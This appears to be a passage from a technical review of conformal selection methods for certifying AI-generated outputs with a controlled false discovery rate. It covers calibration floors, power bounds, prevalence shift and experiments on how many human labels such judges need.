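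But k depends on the data, and all the p-values share one calibration set. For independent draws from one population, Jin and Candès handle both problems by analysing one output at a time. They show that the p-values tend to rise and fall together, and the Benjamini-Hochberg rule remains valid under this kind of dependence. They give a separate argument for data that are only exchangeable.

### What a poor judge costs

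Suppose a judge scores outputs at random, 20% of outputs are unacceptable, and α is 0.1. On average, 20% of the outputs in any non-empty accepted batch will be unacceptable. The procedure still keeps the FDR at or below 10%, so it must accept nothing at least half the time, since an empty batch counts as 0% unacceptable. As the numbers of labels and new outputs grow, the judge's power falls to zero.

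So a poor judge reduces power but leaves the FDR guarantee intact. The example also shows a limit of the guarantee, which is that it covers only the average over all batches, and empty batches count as 0%. An FDR of 10% can mean that half the batches are empty and the rest average 20% false discoveries, twice what the user wanted.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, and Deng and Fu (2026) point out in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that it need not hold for the particular set a user has. Suppose a user has 19 calibration items and sets the cut-off just above the highest-scoring unacceptable one. On average, at most 5% of new outputs will be unacceptable and score above the cut-off. But if a fifth of all outputs are unacceptable, one calibration set in 20 will put the cut-off so low that the figure is about 15% or more. The user could not tell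 from the 19 labels whether theirs was such a set.

### The floor set by the calibration set

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which an output gets by outscoring every unacceptable calibration item. The rule accepts k outputs only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m. Any accepted batch must therefore satisfy 1/(n + 1) ≤ αk/m, or:

k ≥ m / (α(n + 1))

If the batch would be smaller than this, the procedure accepts nothing. The table gives the minimum for 500 new outputs.

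| Calibration items | Smallest p-value | Minimum accepted, α = 0.05 | Minimum accepted, α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1/31 | 323 | 162 |
| 150 | 1/151 | 67 | 34 |
| 600 | 1/601 | 17 | 9 |

Gui and colleagues used these calibration sets in their experiments with 100, 500 and 2,000 labels. They kept 30% of the labels for calibration and had 500 new outputs to choose from.

A minimum of 323 accepted outputs is a severe restriction. If only half of the 500 outputs are acceptable, a batch of 323 must contain at least 73 unacceptable ones, or 23%. To keep the FDR at 5%, the procedure can accept such a batch in at most about 22% of runs. With 30 calibration items and α = 0.05, every accepted output must also score higher than every unacceptable calibration item, because the next smallest p-value, 2/31, is above 0.05. If a rater wrongly marked one acceptable calibration item as unacceptable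 and it scored near the top, that error could therefore cause the procedure to accept no outputs.

Collecting a larger batch does not help much, because the minimum number of outputs the procedure can accept, if it accepts any, is a fixed share of the batch. At α = 0.05, that share is about 65% with 30 calibration items, 13% with 150 and 3% with 600. With fewer than 19 calibration items, the procedure cannot accept anything at that level. Accepting a single output out of 500 would require 9,999.

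*What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design* (Malekpouri and Lotfi, 2026) gives an example of this floor in gene editing. The task was to select guides (the RNA sequences that direct the editing tool) that would cause few cuts in the wrong places. The public benchmark has laboratory results for only ten guides, and when these were split between calibration and testing, the method accepted no guides in at least 96.7% of splits. Certifying one guide from a pool of 2,000 at α = 0.1 would take 19,999 tested guides.

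Randomised p-values remove the floor. If c unacceptable calibration items score at least as high as an output, the output gets a random p-value between c/(n + 1) and (c + 1)/(n + 1). Each of the top three outputs in the worked example would get its own random p-value between 0 and 0.05. Jin and Candès originally included this randomisation in their p-values. Deng and Fu, who calibrate on unacceptable items only, prove that it keeps the FDR at or below α when the draws are independent. They also show that giving the smallest draws to the highest-scoring outputs can push the FDR above α.

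Independent draws make acceptance partly a matter of luck, so an output can be accepted while a higher-scoring one is rejected. Randomising also adds no information about the scores of bad outputs. Deng and Fu conclude that it can produce extra acceptances but does not generally replace a larger calibration set.

### How much power to expect

Let F₋(s) be the probability that an output is unacceptable and scores at least s, F₊(s) the probability that it is acceptable and scores at least s, and F(s) their sum. As the calibration set and the batch of new outputs grow, the cut-off approaches s*, the lowest score at which F₋(s)/F(s) is at most α. Gui and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, the power approaches the share of acceptable outputs above it:

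power → F₊(s*) / P(acceptable)

Suppose a judge gives each output a score s between 0 and 1, with density 2s for acceptable outputs and 2(1 − s) for unacceptable ones. Its AUROC is then 0.83. If 80% of outputs are acceptable and α is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.38 and the power is 85%. If only 60% are acceptable, the cut-off rises to 0.71 and the power falls to 49%, although the AUROC is unchanged. Power therefore depends on the model that wrote the outputs as well as on the judge.

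The p-values depend only on the order of the scores. Jin and Candès show that the limiting power is highest when the score rises with the probability that the output is acceptable given its features. A fitted probability is therefore a natural choice of score.

For finite samples, Gui and colleagues bound the gap between observed and true frequencies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the relevant frequencies in the calibration set are all within ε_n of their true values, and those in the new batch are within ε_m, where:

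ε_n = √(log(8/δ) / (2n)), ε_m = √(log(8/δ) / (2m))

The cut-off then lies between two values. The higher one, τ_high, assumes that every error goes against the user. It is the lowest score s at which

(1 + nF₋(s) + nε_n) / ((n + 1)(F(s) − ε_m)) ≤ α

The lower one, τ_low, has the signs of both error terms reversed. Raising the cut-off can only reduce power, so the share of acceptable outputs that the procedure actually accepts satisfies:

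(F₊(τ_high) − ε_m) / (P(acceptable) + ε_m) ≤ realised power ≤ (F₊(τ_low) + ε_m) / (P(acceptable) − ε_m)

The printed statement of this result swaps F₋ with F₊, one cut-off with the other, and n with m in the error terms, so readers who check it should work from the proof.

With δ = 0.05, ε_n is 0.29 for 30 calibration items, 0.13 for 150 and 0.065 for 600. Halving this error takes four times as many labels. The lower bound on power is useless unless ε_n is below α, which takes at least 254 calibration items at α = 0.1 and 1,016 at α = 0.05.

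Even that is often far too few. For the invented judge with 80% acceptable outputs, the bound guarantees no power with 2,000 calibration items, regardless of the number of new outputs. With 10,000 calibration items and 10,000 new outputs, it guarantees 69% power, compared with the limit of 85%. The bound has to hold for unlucky samples and every score distribution, so it is a poor guide to how many labels a project needs. The power that Gui and colleagues measured with a few hundred labels is a better guide.

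### Dividing labels between fitting and calibration

Labels used for fitting improve the ranking, and labels used for calibration lower the floor and make the cut-off more stable. Suppose a developer has 400 labels to divide, a judge with 14 parameters, 500 new outputs and α = 0.05. By the k/(2n) approximation for the judge's excess loss, where k is the number of parameters and n the number of fitting labels, the options compare as follows:

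| Fitting labels | Calibration labels | Approximate excess loss | Minimum accepted out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 350 | 0.14 | 29 |
| 150 | 250 | 0.047 | 40 |
| 250 | 150 | 0.028 | 67 |
| 350 | 50 | 0.020 | 197 |

Fitting on too many or too few of the labels works badly. Increasing the fitting labels from 250 to 350 barely improves the judge but nearly triples the minimum batch size. Reducing them from 150 to 50 triples the excess loss and lowers the minimum batch size by only 11. Gui and colleagues recommend using 30–50% of the labels for fitting, after setting aside 20% to tune the features. A developer who already has a good score, such as a prompted judge's probability of "yes", can skip fitting and use every label for calibration.

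*Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (Huo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids much of this trade-off. It builds the score from all the data, including the unlabelled new outputs, and still calibrates on every item labelled unacceptable. Ordinarily this would invalidate the calibration, because a judge fitted to the calibration items scores them differently from new outputs. The method corrects for this by swapping the new output with calibration items, rebuilding the score after each swap, and checking how extreme the original arrangement was. Huo and colleagues prove that the FDR stays at or below α for any sample size.

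The general version requires a lot of computation because it goes through every possible reordering of the calibration items and the new output. The computation becomes manageable if the score treats all of these items symmetrically, because reordering them then changes nothing and each new output needs only one score function.

### False discovery rate and marginal risk

Work on selective prediction usually controls the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of bad accepted outputs divided by the expected number accepted. This differs slightly from the FDR, which is the average across batches of the share of accepted outputs that are bad. The FDR counts every batch equally, while the marginal FDR gives more weight to batches with more accepted outputs.

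The FDR and the marginal FDR can differ widely. Suppose a procedure accepts 100 outputs with 5 bad ones half the time, and 2 outputs with 1 bad one the other half. The FDR is the average of 5% and 50%, or 27.5%, but the marginal FDR is 6/102, or 5.9%. For the random judge above, the marginal FDR is higher, at 20%, while the FDR is at most 10% because many of its batches are empty.

Gui and colleagues prefer the FDR to the marginal FDR partly because no procedure that ever accepts an output can control the marginal FDR when every output is bad. The marginal FDR is then 100%, whereas the FDR is the probability of accepting at least one output. They also argue that Geifman and El-Yaniv's selective prediction method may be too cautious, since it accounts for possible errors at many candidate cut-offs at once. But that method limits the risk with high probability over calibration samples, which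 is closer to what a user with one calibration set wants to know. For large batches with a stable cut-off, the FDR and the marginal FDR are nearly the same.

A simpler alternative is to pick a cut-off that appears to meet the target error rate on the calibration set, with no correction. Malekpouri and Lotfi found that this tuned cut-off accepted about twice as many guides as conformal selection and exceeded the target error rate in 37–47% of splits. When they set it to accept the same number of guides as conformal selection, both methods had an error rate of 0.001. Conformal selection helped by choosing a cautious cut-off automatically and with a proof, but it did not make a batch of a given size safer.

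### When the new outputs contain more bad ones

The share of bad outputs can change after calibration, for example when users start asking harder questions. In *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, Choi (2026) calculates how high the FDR can rise when bad outputs become more common but score as they did before. If their share is a in the reference set and b among the new outputs, the worst-case FDR in large samples is b × min(1, α/a). With 20% bad outputs in the reference set, 80% among the new ones and α = 0.1, the FDR can approach 40%. If bad outputs become rarer, the guarantee still holds.

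One protection is to compare each new output only with the unacceptable calibration items, which makes the denominator of the p-value their number plus one. The share of bad outputs in the reference set then no longer matters, but the smallest possible p-value becomes much larger. In the worked example, which has four unacceptable items, it would be 1/5, and the procedure would accept nothing.

A better remedy is to label a small random sample of the new outputs and calibrate on that. In Choi's example, 80 of 100 labelled outputs are unacceptable, and with α = 0.1 the procedure would have to accept at least 50 of 500 outputs. Adding 199 unacceptable items from the old reference set would lower that minimum to 15, but this is safe only if unacceptable outputs score alike in both populations. Choi also derives a correction for when they don't, but the corrected procedure never accepts an output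 that calibrating on the new sample alone would have excluded.

Another approach gives more weight to calibration items that resemble the new outputs. With this weighting, the false discovery rate (FDR) under the Benjamini-Hochberg rule can slightly exceed its target, α. *Almost Controlled* (2026) constructs an example in which α is 0.1 and the FDR is about 0.1 + 0.188/√n, or 0.106 with 1,000 calibration items.

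### Reusing labels and relaxing the assumptions

**Interactive selection.** *ACS* lets the analyst also use calibration labels to fit the judge. It pools the calibration items with the new outputs and removes them one at a time, lowest score first. After each removal, it estimates the share of the remaining new outputs that are unacceptable. While the estimate is above α, the analyst may refit the judge using the labels of removed calibration items, and of any removed outputs a person has checked, then reorder the remaining items. The procedure stops when the estimate falls to α or below and accepts the new outputs that are left. The FDR guarantee still holds because the analyst never uses the labels of the remaining calibration items to choose the order.

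**Online selection with feedback.** The Benjamini-Hochberg rule needs the whole batch before it can accept anything, but a live system has to decide on each output as it arrives. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) gives the system an error budget equal to α times the number of outputs accepted so far. Each decision uses an amount of the budget equal to the p-value threshold for that output. If a person later confirms that the output was acceptable, the system returns that amount to the budget.

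For example, with α = 0.1 and 30 accepted outputs, the budget is 3. If past thresholds total 2.8, 0.2 remains for new decisions. If people then confirm outputs whose thresholds total 1.5, the remaining budget rises to 1.7. Human feedback can arrive late or cover only the accepted outputs. For conformal p-values, the guarantee applies to the marginal FDR.

**General risk control.** An answer with a small omission is less harmful than one that is entirely wrong, but a yes/no verdict can treat them alike. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) replaces the verdict with a loss L between 0 and 1. For each new output, the method computes a nonnegative number E, called a risk-adjusted e-value, such that the expected value of L × E is at most 1. It accepts the output if E is at least 1/α. The loss on an accepted output is then at most α × L × E, because αE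 is at least 1, so the expected loss from accepting outputs this way is at most α.

The rule accepts an output if its value, (1 + total loss of the calibration items that look at least as safe as the output) / (n + 1), is at most α. If each of the four unacceptable items in the worked example had a loss of 0.3, the output that scored 0.30 would have a value of (1 + 0.9)/20 = 0.095, and the rule would accept it at α = 0.1. With yes/no losses, its value is 0.20, which is above α.

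This version limits the expected loss per output received, counting the loss as zero for outputs sent to a person, so a system could accept a few risky outputs and still meet the limit. Bai and Jin also have a version that limits the average loss per accepted output, which is the FDR when losses are yes/no.

**Selective auditing.** All of these guarantees need assumptions about how past and future data are related. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) removes these assumptions by continuing to collect labels. A person checks every output whose confidence score is below a threshold, and a random share γ of the rest. An error found in a random check raises the threshold, and an error found in a compulsory check lowers it slightly.

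The method controls the share of all errors that escape checking, whereas the FDR is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the target is 10%, about 10 errors may escape. Those 10 errors are 1.25% of the accepted outputs if the system accepts 800 unchecked, but 20% if it accepts only 50.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that the gap between the actual share and the target is at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where η controls how far the threshold moves each time. With η and γ both at 0.1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 takes 400 expected errors. A system that is wrong 2% of the time would be expected to make that many in 20,000 outputs, and people would have to check at least 2,000 of those outputs on average.

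## Experiments on question answering and X-ray reports with a few hundred labels

Gui and colleagues tested Conformal Alignment with 100, 500 and 2,000 labels and concluded that a few hundred were enough in practice. Their models are now old, and no person judged the outputs, so the result may not hold for human verdicts on current systems.

### Trivia and reading comprehension

The experiments used two 13-billion-parameter models, OPT-13B (2022) and LLaMA-2-13B-chat (2023). The models answered 8,000 TriviaQA questions from memory and 7,700 CoQA questions with a passage to read. Each model wrote 20 answers to every question. The first was the answer to be judged, and the features came from all 20.

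In each run, Gui and colleagues drew a reference set and 500 new outputs at random. They used 20% of the reference set to tune the features, 50% to fit the judge and 30% to calibrate the cut-off. A set of 100 labels left 50 for fitting and 30 for calibration, while a set of 2,000 left 1,000 and 600. They tested target FDRs from 5% to 95% and averaged the results over 500 runs.

The average FDR stayed within the target at every size, as the theorem predicts, so this result mainly confirms that the procedure worked as designed. The power figures are more informative because no theorem predicts how high they will be.

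On TriviaQA with a 5% target, power reached about 0.50 for LLaMA-2 but was close to zero for OPT. Much of the difference arose because about half of OPT's answers were unacceptable under the labelling rule, compared with at most a quarter of LLaMA-2's. If 375 of 500 answers are acceptable, a power of 0.50 means accepting about 188 of them along with perhaps 10 unacceptable ones, which leaves about 300 for staff to check.

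More labels raised power slightly, mostly at strict targets. At looser targets, 100 labels did about as well as 2,000. Larger reference sets also made the FDR and power vary less between runs, which matters to a developer who will run the procedure only once. At a 5% target with 30 calibration items, the minimum batch size is so large that some runs can produce large batches and others empty ones, a difference that an average over many runs can hide. Five hundred labels look adequate for these data, but 100 are risky when the target is strict.

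### Features, classifiers and splits

Gui and colleagues compared the features by fitting a judge to each one alone, using 2,000 labels. For OPT, the best two features were degree and eccentricity computed from word overlap, which measure how much an answer resembles the other 19. The worst were P(True) (the model's own probability that its answer is true) and the number of meaning groups. The order was similar for LLaMA-2. In the full judge, word-overlap features were also among those that contributed most to the predictions, and the number of meaning groups contributed almost nothing.

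The labels came from word overlap with a reference answer, which may have given features that measure word overlap an unfair advantage in this ranking. A model that keeps giving the same short answer will tend to score well on both the labels and those features. Human verdicts might favour the features that compare meanings.

Random forests and XGBoost gave similar results to logistic regression on both sets of questions, and 500 labels were again enough. The features already summarise the 20 answers, which may be why using a more flexible classifier made little difference.

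Gui and colleagues also varied how they split 2,000 labels. Power fell slightly when they used 10% or 70% for fitting instead of 30% or 50%. It also fell slightly when they used more than 20% to tune the features. They therefore advise using 20% for tuning and 30–50% for fitting.

The split matters more with fewer labels. In a repeat of the test with 100 labelled X-ray reports, 10% and 70% were both poor choices. At 10%, there are only 10 labels to fit a judge with 12 features, and at 70%, only 10 are left for calibration, which is too few for the procedure to accept anything at a 5% target.

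### Trusting the model's own confidence

Gui and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that accepts an answer whenever P(True) is at least 1 − α. With a 10% target, it accepts answers to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.9. The baseline exceeded the target FDR because the models were overconfident, and it accepted fewer of the good answers than their method did. If the probabilities had been accurate, the baseline would have been too cautious, because answers with probabilities of 0.9 or more would be right more than 90% of the time on average.

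But the baseline used no labels, while Conformal Alignment used at least 100. The comparison can help someone decide whether to collect labels. It does not show that a judge with many features beats the model's own confidence when both have the same labels.

The single-feature runs are closer to a fair test. In one of them, Gui and colleagues gave the judge only P(True) and used the labels to fit it and set the cut-off. The FDR stayed within the target, but power was among the lowest of any feature, and close to zero for OPT at strict targets. As with Platt scaling, recalibrating P(True) this way does not improve its ranking of the answers. The labels controlled the error rate, but most of the power came from the other features. Those features require 19 extra answers per question, so some of their advantage comes from more computation.

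Newer models have similar problems with recalibration. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested classifiers that decide whether an action may go ahead, with a target error rate of letting through at most 1% of the cases they should block. With an uncorrected cut-off, Claude Sonnet 4 let through 4.0%. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression changed nothing. A conformal cut-off reduced the error rate to 0.8%, but the share of legitimate cases allowed also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the conformal cut-off reduced the error rate from 1.5% to 0.1%, but the share of legitimate cases allowed fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o probably gave many cases the same score, in which case no cut-off could have produced an error rate close to 1%.

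A correction learned on one task may also be wrong for another. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) found that language models were overconfident when extracting facts from radiology reports and underconfident on drug labels. On the radiology reports, GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick were about equally accurate, but GPT-4.1 had to reject far more of its extractions to meet the same target because its confidence was less useful for distinguishing correct extractions from incorrect ones.

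### Chest X-ray reports

Gui and colleagues repeated their experiment on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. They trained a small model on 43,300 examples to write reports, then had it write ten for each new scan. The judge used the same features as before except P(True), which this model could not provide.

The FDR again stayed within the target. 500 labels were enough for satisfactory power, and 2,000 improved it only slightly. Power was lower than in question answering. Gui and colleagues suggest that report writing is harder and that their model had too little training, and they expect better models to do better.

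Word-overlap features were again the most useful. The X-ray labels came from a program that compared medical findings, so this result makes it less likely that these features did well on TriviaQA only because the labels there also measured word overlap. Gui and colleagues think the meaning-based features may have done worse because reports are longer and more complicated than trivia answers.

### No person ruled on the outputs

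The main weakness of these experiments is the labels. For the questions, the labels came from the 0.3 ROUGE-L rule. For the X-rays, a program called CheXbert compared the generated report with the radiologist's on 14 findings. The generated report counted as acceptable if at least 12 matched, so it could fail to mention a collapsed lung and still pass.

An example from Gui and colleagues shows the problem. A TriviaQA question asks for the name of the club where Sally Bowles works in the film *Cabaret*. The reference answer is "KitKat" and LLaMA-2 answered "Kit Kat Klub". The two answers share no complete word, so the label was "unacceptable". The judge gave LLaMA-2's answer 0.505, above the cut-off of 0.388, so the experiment counted a correct acceptance as an error. Wrong answers can also get the label "acceptable". If the reference were "the Battle of Hastings", the answer "the Battle of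 Naseby" would share three of its four words and pass easily.

An FDR of 5% in these experiments therefore means that 5% of accepted answers failed the overlap rule. A reader might reject a higher or lower share. Human verdicts may take more labels to learn, because human raters are less consistent than a fixed rule. But careful raters would remove cases like "Kit Kat Klub", which are effectively random noise for a judge, and this could reduce the number of labels needed.

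Gui and colleagues acknowledge this gap for CheXbert and call the choice of label an open problem. *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* allows for imperfect labels in a different application, but its proof of FDR control holds only in the limit of large samples.

The choice of labelling rule can greatly change how many of a judge's verdicts can be accepted. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) prompted language models to judge whether answers were correct without seeing a reference, searching the web when unsure. They used labelled answers to set how confident a judge had to be before they accepted its verdict. With Qwen3-14B judging answers to Natural Questions and a target of at most 15% wrong verdicts, they could accept verdicts on 56% of answers when another language model supplied the labels,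 but on none when the labels came from exact matching or a word-overlap score. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, they could accept verdicts on 64% of answers with the language model's labels and 3–4% with the other two. The error rate stayed within the target under all three rules because the method controls disagreement with whatever labels it receives.

### Getting more from the same labels

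*ACS*, the method that refits the judge during selection, used the same questions, models and X-rays, with reference sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 labels. Its advantage in power over ordinary conformal selection was clearest with 100 labels and XGBoost. Power rose further when people checked the rejected outputs and their verdicts were added to the fitting data.

The size of the gain with 100 labels partly reflects the experiments' design. Only 10% of the reference set was used for initial fitting, so the ordinary judge had 10 labels to learn from. Gui and colleagues' split would have given it 30 to 50. *ACS* could also learn from the calibration labels, while the ordinary judge could not. Using more labels for initial fitting would probably have narrowed the gap. As before, the labels came from the overlap rule and the CheXbert comparison.

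*Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* deals with answers that arrive one at a time. Repeating the usual procedure after each arrival can reverse an earlier acceptance. Suppose the target is 10% and the first answer has a p-value of 0.1, which is just low enough to accept. If the second has a p-value of 0.2, the limits become 0.05 for the first answer and 0.1 for the second. Neither qualifies, so the procedure withdraws the first answer, which a live system may already have sent to the user. The online method never withdraws an acceptance, although it can accept an earlier answer later.

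With 400 labels for fitting and 400 for calibration, the online method kept the average FDR within the target on TriviaQA and CoQA after 50, 100, 150 and 200 answers. This extends the earlier result to a new setting but not to a newer model, since the answers again came from LLaMA-2. Lu and colleagues have a version that also updates the calibration set as people check outputs, so the number of labels can grow while the system is running.

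### Mathematics and code with 100 to 300 labels

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, tested Conformal Labeling on newer models. The method ranks answers by a score computed from the model's own token probabilities, so it trains no judge and uses all the labels for calibration. Automatic labels are much closer to the truth in these experiments than on trivia questions, because mathematics problems have known solutions and programs can be run against tests.

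The experiments used 300 calibration items for each of two mathematics sets and 100 for HumanEval+, a set of coding tasks. The target was 5%, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs.

| Task | Model | Errors if all accepted | Errors among accepted | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 4.9% | 94.8% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 5.2% | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.2% | 4.8% | 47.8% |
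| MATH-L5 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 8.9% | 5.0% | 78.4% |
| MATH-L5 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4.3% | 4.1% | 97.9% |
| MATH-L5 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.0% | 4.7% | 51.4% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.3% | 4.8% | 75.5% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 2.3% | 2.4% | 100% |
| HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.6% | 0.7% | 100% |

The high power figures are less impressive because accepting every answer would have met the target in three of the nine rows and come close in several others. In the third row, the method accepted 47.8% of the correct answers and 47.6% of all answers, so the score barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The method probably accepted nearly all answers in some runs and almost none in others.

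On MATH-L5 with a 2.5% target, Huang and colleagues replaced the token-probability score with the share of repeated attempts that reached the same answer. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, power rose from 27% to 95%. Some of the gain came from a lower initial error rate, 6.2% instead of 8.9%, but agreement between repeated answers was still much more useful than the model's token probabilities, as it had been on TriviaQA.

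Huang and colleagues also report a huge advantage over the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, with power of 94.8% against 0.1% in the first row. This is not an advantage over Conformal Alignment. Their p-value is (c + U)/(n₀ + 1), where n₀ is the number of unacceptable calibration items, c is the number of those that score as more reliable than the new output, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. They compare the k-th smallest p-value with αk(n + 1)/(m(n₀ + 1)), where n is the number of calibration items and m the number of new outputs. The n₀ + 1 cancels, leaving:

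(c + U)/(n + 1) ≤ αk/m

Conformal selection with randomised p-values uses this rule. The weak competing method applied the Benjamini-Hochberg rule to p-values with n₀ + 1 in the denominator, without the correction.

Their comparison with a cut-off tuned on the labels is also hard to interpret. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking on HumanEval+, accepting every answer gives an error rate of 2.3%, yet the tuned cut-off reached only 43% power with a 5% error target. The search started with the most reliable-looking answers and apparently stopped as soon as the observed error rate passed 5%, so one early mistake could end it. A search for the loosest cut-off that met the target would have accepted everything. On ImageNet photographs, the tuned cut-off had 63.1% power and Conformal Labeling 72.3%, but another table in the paper lists 63.9% for Conformal Labeling with apparently the same model, data and score.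 The advantage over a well-tuned cut-off may therefore be small.

### What one run can look like

Huang and colleagues also measured how much results vary between runs, using Qwen3-32B's answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They set a target error rate of 10% among accepted answers.

| Calibration labels | Runs above 10% errors | Error rate exceeded in one run in ten |
|---|---|---|
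| 10 | 42% | 21.4% |
| 50 | 45% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 46% | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 11.4% |

More labels reduced how far runs exceeded the target, but not how often. Someone who can tolerate 14% errors in an unlucky batch might be satisfied with 100 calibration labels, but others need more labels or a stricter target.

On MATH-L5 with a 3% target, extra labels mainly increased power. Conformal Labeling accepted 0.4% of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's correct answers with 10 calibration labels, 51% with 50 and 67% with 100.

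Badshah and colleagues aimed for a stronger guarantee, that the true error rate would be within the target with 95% confidence. They set each cut-off using an upper confidence limit on the error rate. This method needs 59 accepted verdicts without a mistake, or 93 with one, to show that the error rate is below 5%. Strictly, the guarantee applies only to cut-offs fixed in advance, and they searched over many. The average error rate still stayed within the target in every test.

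Their results for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers show a larger benefit from labels than Gui and colleagues found. The table gives the judge's coverage.

| Calibration labels | TriviaQA, 5% target | TriviaQA, 10% target | HotpotQA, 15% target | HotpotQA, 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 38% | 25% | 55% |
| 500 | 8% | 54% | 41% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 63% | 49% | 74% |
| 1,500 | 15% | 66% | 53% | 77% |

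Most of the gain came within the first 1,000 labels. At a 20% target on TriviaQA, 200 labels gave 96% coverage, so extra labels again mattered most when the target was strict. The stronger guarantee probably explains much of the difference from Gui and colleagues, because a confidence limit based on few labels must leave a large margin for sampling error.

These tests are more recent than the original ones, but they use only models from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, which makes loose targets easy to meet but unacceptable examples scarce. At an error rate of 2%, a random sample of 300 labeled outputs contains about six unacceptable ones, and the cut-off depends on how those six happen to score.

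## Other experiments that vary the number of labels

Researchers have also tested judges against human ratings, using between four labels per task and almost ten thousand in total. A few labels were often enough to correct how a capable model used a rating scale. Learning finer distinctions took many more, and badly chosen labels sometimes made a judge worse.

### Four to sixteen labels for each search query

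To compare search engines, researchers need to know how relevant each passage is to each query. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write short Python programs that grade the passages. Opus wrote three programs per query, and a passage's final grade was the average of the programs' grades, rounded down. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program checks whether a passage mentions the Salvation Army and whether any sentence combines a word for founding with 1865 or 1878.

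The human labels came from TREC, a search evaluation that the US standards agency NIST organises. NIST's assessors grade passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (dedicated to the query, with an exact answer). In one version of the method, Opus also saw up to 16 graded passages for the query and had to infer general rules from them. For comparison, Agichtein and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model with LoRA on the same labels, with a separate classifier for each query. The table shows agreement with NIST's grades, measured by a version of Krippendorff's alpha that penalises large differences in grade more than small ones.

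| Labels per query | Programs, 2019 | Programs, 2020 | Programs, 2021 | Classifier, 2019 | Classifier, 2020 | Classifier, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 | 0.483 | 0.653 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.587 | 0.708 | 0.582 | 0.465 | 0.513 |
| 8 | 0.704 | 0.618 | 0.729 | – | – | – |
| 12 | 0.734 | 0.625 | 0.747 | – | – | – |
| 16 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.750 | 0.706 | 0.543 | 0.665 |

Sixteen labels raised the programs' alpha by about 0.10 to 0.17, and more than half of the gain came from the first four. The classifier started lower and gained more between 4 and 16 labels. The difference is probably because Opus already had the grading guidelines and a lot of general knowledge, so it mainly needed the labels to learn where the assessors drew the line between grades. Without labels, the programs gave a 0 to more than a quarter of the passages that NIST had graded 3 in the 2019 and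 2020 sets. With 16 labels, they did so for 1% of those passages in the 2019 set and 8% in the 2020 set.

The first row still involves some labels, because Opus always saw graded passages from three other queries and the typical share of each grade. At 16 labels per query, the 54 queries in the 2020 set require 864 labels in total.

The curve looks nearly flat between 12 and 16 labels, but it would probably have risen further with more labels. In separate runs with 64 labels per query, alpha reached 0.785, 0.724 and 0.826 on the three sets. Some of that increase may be due to chance, because results for the same method differed by up to 0.075 between runs.

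Agichtein and colleagues designed the method on these three sets, so results on other collections are a better test. Sixteen labels raised alpha by 0.15 on the 2022 set and by 0.12 on a collection of Covid-19 research, but by only 0.03 on Robust04, a collection of long documents, few of which are relevant to any one query.

The model that wrote the programs mattered more than the labels. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as the writer, 16 labels gave alphas of 0.521, 0.467 and 0.438, all below what Opus achieved without any labels.

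Revising the programs using the same 16 labels also helped little. Agichtein and colleagues showed Opus its programs' mistakes on the labelled passages and asked it to revise the programs. Errors on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, but alpha on other passages changed by no more than 0.006. The revisions had corrected errors on individual passages without improving the general rules.

Fine-tuning does better with more labels. Gienapp and colleagues, who developed the classifier, released predictions for the 2020 queries from versions trained on 64 to 256 labels each. Agichtein and colleagues rescored them on the simpler question of whether a passage is relevant at all. Alpha was 0.81 with 64 or 128 labels, 0.83 with 192 and 0.88 with 256, compared with 0.67 for the programs with 16 labels.

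These figures somewhat overstate the classifier's performance. The share of relevant passages in that test ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the query, so a judge could score well by getting each query's share roughly right. On the 28 queries with more than 50 relevant passages, the 64-label classifier's alpha was 0.68. Fine-tuning on so few labels was also sensitive to the training settings. With the original settings, classifiers trained on 16 labels marked almost every passage relevant, and Agichtein and colleagues had to find new settings using eight of the 2019 queries.

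### Which passages to label

The 16 passages in these experiments covered all the grades equally. Picking such a set requires already knowing the grades, so an assessor starting with no grades should expect smaller gains.

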